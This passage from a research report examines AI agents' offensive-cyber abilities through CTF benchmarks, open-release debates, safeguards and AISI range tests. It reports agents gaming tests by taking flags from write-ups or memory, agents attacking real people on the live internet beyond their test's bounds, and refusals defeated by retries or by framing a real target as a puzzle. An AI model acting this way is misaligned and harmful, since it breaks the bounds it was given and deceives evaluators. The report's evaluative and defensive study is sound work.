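5. If the flag came from the target after that step, CTF-Abacus counts a genuine solve. If it came from the target without such a step, the exploit is "undemonstrated".

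Human reviewers checked the 127 flags that appeared only in a model's reasoning. They decided that the model had properly worked out 115 of them, recalled nine, guessed one and picked one up from elsewhere in the run, while one remained unclear.

The fourth step is the least certain because CTF-Abacus has no official solutions to compare with, so the team ran it with two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Security researchers also rechecked 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts of an undemonstrated exploit.

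Milner and colleagues applied the method to 1,435 attempts by six recent models, all using D-CIPHER, on 240 puzzles. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Depending on the collection, CTF-Abacus found evidence of a real exploit behind 62% to 87% of them. The table gives the median across the six models:

| Collection | Runs that recovered the flag | Recovered flags with a real exploit |
|---|---|---|
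| CTFTiny, a small test collection | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Overall, 72.9% of the flags followed a real exploit and 10.9% came from reasoning that the reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Of these, 151 were exposed in the environment and only 17 involved recall or lookup, so most weren't cases of cheating. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that a legitimate solution to a very easy puzzle can look like a shortcut.

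Two of the 17 cases began when the agent couldn't reach its target. On an InterCode-CTF puzzle, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it needed, described the puzzle as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. On a Cybench puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't find the target website, so it went to the contest organisers' public code repository and took the flag from a write-up. D-CIPHER had no search tool in this test, so an ordinary internet connection was enough to look up an answer.

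The small number of recalled flags is compatible with the much greater leakage that Lee and colleagues suspected, because CTF-Abacus detects leakage only when a model produces the flag without doing the work. If the model remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out, the record contains a real exploit and CTF-Abacus counts a genuine solve. That solve shows that the agent can perform the attack, but not that it could have discovered it. Only new puzzles can test that, so live contests complement CTF-Abacus.

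The Hack The Box collection, which Milner and colleagues credit to EnIGMA's paper, did fairly well in the audit. EnIGMA had solved 26% of it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the median for the newer models was 87%, and 81% of the recovered flags came from real exploits. Ranking the six models by verified exploits instead of captured flags gave an almost unrelated order, with a correlation of −0.06, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 50 puzzles, though, a difference of one or two may be enough to reorder the models. The audit didn't cover EnIGMA's original runs, but a similar check should be possible, since Udeshi and colleagues used transcripts of those runs for their own comparison.

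## EnIGMA in the debate over AI-enabled cyberattacks

The EnIGMA team acknowledged that its agent is useful to both defenders and attackers. According to NYU Tandon, it could help security staff find and fix weaknesses faster, but someone could also misuse it. The team told Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI about its results. It also published the scaffold and its reformatted copies of the puzzles, and Zhuo and colleagues thank the team for both in their Cyber-Zero paper.

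Telling the companies made practical sense. EnIGMA got its best results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which people could use only through services Anthropic controlled, so the company could refuse requests or close accounts. Meta had less control because anyone could download its LLaMA models and run them privately. NYU Tandon doesn't say what the three companies did with the information.

Meet Udeshi, an NYU doctoral student who co-wrote the EnIGMA paper, told NYU Tandon that hacking puzzles are "very good simulations", though not true cybersecurity problems. Udeshi thinks an agent that can solve them has skills that carry over to other security work, such as checking real systems for weaknesses, where it could try hundreds of approaches unaided. Udeshi presented this persistence as a benefit to defenders, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. NYU Tandon doesn't quote Abramovich, the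 lead author, who may not share these views.

### The arguments over open release

One argument for publishing hacking agents is that defenders and independent testers need them. Shao and colleagues said they released NYU CTF Bench and its agent so that other researchers could develop better ways of finding and fixing flaws. Openness also lets outsiders check results. It allowed Lee and colleagues to enter EnIGMA in live contests, and Zhuo and colleagues to find and repair broken puzzles.

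There is also some direct evidence that AI helps defenders. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to search a copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But they used leading general-purpose models, so the exercise supports defensive AI in general more than the release of EnIGMA.

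Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade were more worried about weak tests. They called language models' hacking skills "underelicited", meaning that earlier tests hadn't drawn out everything the models could do. For example, Google DeepMind's agent had solved only 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF puzzles with Gemini 1.0, but Palisade's simple agent later solved nearly all of its own set with GPT-4o. Google's Project Naptime also improved the agent used on a Meta security test, raising scores from 5% to 100% on one type of memory flaw and from 24% to 76% on another.

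If a company tests its model with a poor scaffold, it may release the model believing it to be harmless. An attacker could then build a better scaffold, which took Palisade only weeks. The DeepMind comparison exaggerates the effect, since the model and the number of attempts changed along with the scaffold. Still, the risk of underestimating a model is a good reason for testers to want strong agents. It is a weaker reason to publish them, because a research team could share its agent privately with AI companies and government institutes, though this would mean fewer independent checks like Palisade's.

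The main argument against openness is that published methods also help people build cheap hacking models that nobody can supervise. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that Cyber-Zero makes it easier to train hacking agents and may lower the barrier to entry for attackers as well as defenders. The small models they trained in EnIGMA's command format came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and models of that size can run on private hardware. Zhuo and colleagues still favour open research, combined with safeguards.

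Since then, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers models whose parameters anyone can download. The best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

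Beginners don't necessarily need open models, though. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had earlier given people up to eight hours to solve a set of puzzles with help from 2025 chatbots. Almost no one solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), they gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. A person stepped in only when a process hung. The newer models were stronger and worked as agents, so the study can't show which change mattered more.

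Releasing EnIGMA probably helped attackers little, since the older New York agent and Palisade's plain agent also did well. It probably did more to spread hacking skill indirectly, through the models that Zhuo and colleagues trained with it, though they might have managed that with another scaffold. The case for caution is stronger for the weights of capable models, which a developer can't withdraw once people have copied them.

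### Refusals and the limits of context

The models in Shao and colleagues' test refused none of the tasks. They may have identified the tasks as legitimate exercises, or they may have had no effective safeguard against this kind of request. The test can't show which, because every task was a puzzle. A better test would present the same technical problem once as a puzzle and once as an attack on a real company, and compare how often the models refused.

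A safeguard that relies on the user's description of the task is easy to defeat, because an attacker can describe a real target as a hacking puzzle. Refusing all requests to solve such puzzles would stop that, but it would also block students, defenders and the people who test models for safety.

Companies can instead look at who is asking and what else they have asked for. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI monitors high-risk users across conversations and has the model refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

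This approach works only while the company controls access. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal. According to TechInformed, government testers also found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

An agent trying to solve a puzzle can also attack real targets when nobody intends it to. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a security challenge that its staff ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. The incident is a reason to enforce a test's boundaries technically, since agents may not respect them.

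### From puzzles to real attacks

A hacking challenge leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Its designer has put a weakness in it, so the player knows that a solution exists and roughly where to look. A real attacker has to choose a target and find out whether there is any way in, and may then have to move through many machines while staff try to detect and remove the intruder.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI agents for security testing in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and concluded that puzzle-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. PACEbench, a 2025 test they list, included websites behind a firewall that filters out suspicious requests, and every agent scored zero on those tasks.

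Attackers can often choose an easy target, while a puzzle player has to solve the puzzle given. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to attack many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The weaknesses in such systems are often public, and an agent can now write the program needed to exploit them. Puzzle scores may therefore be a better guide to the danger for neglected servers than for well-defended companies.

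Criminals are already using AI to target more than known flaws. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a RUSI commentary from September 2026, cites a Google report on criminals who were preparing a large campaign around a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to help develop the attack code. This is stronger evidence of misuse than any score on hacking challenges, although it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

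### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the accompanying programme, Project Glasswing, as a form of differential access that gave a few major technology companies the model first so that they could secure their software. By contrast, EnIGMA was released to everyone at once.

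AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

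The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders. The test also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

The research group Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with earlier models in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a vulnerability, or weakness in software, from exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

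The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

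Epoch AI's index includes InterCode-CTF, Cybench and part of NYU CTF Bench, three of the four collections used to test EnIGMA. Mythos Preview nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench, where EnIGMA had solved 20% of the challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over other models came from newer tests based on real software and simulated networks, because the older puzzles had become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

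### The Zero Energy range

AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table compares it with the earlier tests:

| | Typical CTF puzzle | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One program, file or server | About 20 machines | Corporate, management and research networks |
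| Planted way in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defences | Few or none | Weak | Strong, with automated protection on machines |
| Staff responding to the attack | None | None | None |
| Result | EnIGMA solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs |

The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with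 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Specially prepared commands like EnIGMA's probably matter less for a model that can make its own tools.

Zero Energy answers the objection that puzzles always contain a planted weakness, and partly answers the one about network size. It doesn't answer the objection about defenders. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

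- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The lack of any response is probably the most important of these, because a typical successful run lasted most of a day or longer, which would give an alert security team time to notice and intervene. The router error also meant that the models didn't have to complete the attack from the position AISI had intended. The network had no cloud services or real users, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

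Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, which is similar to Palisade's argument about weak tests. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

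Tests on real software and hardware also show rapid progress, but with clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".
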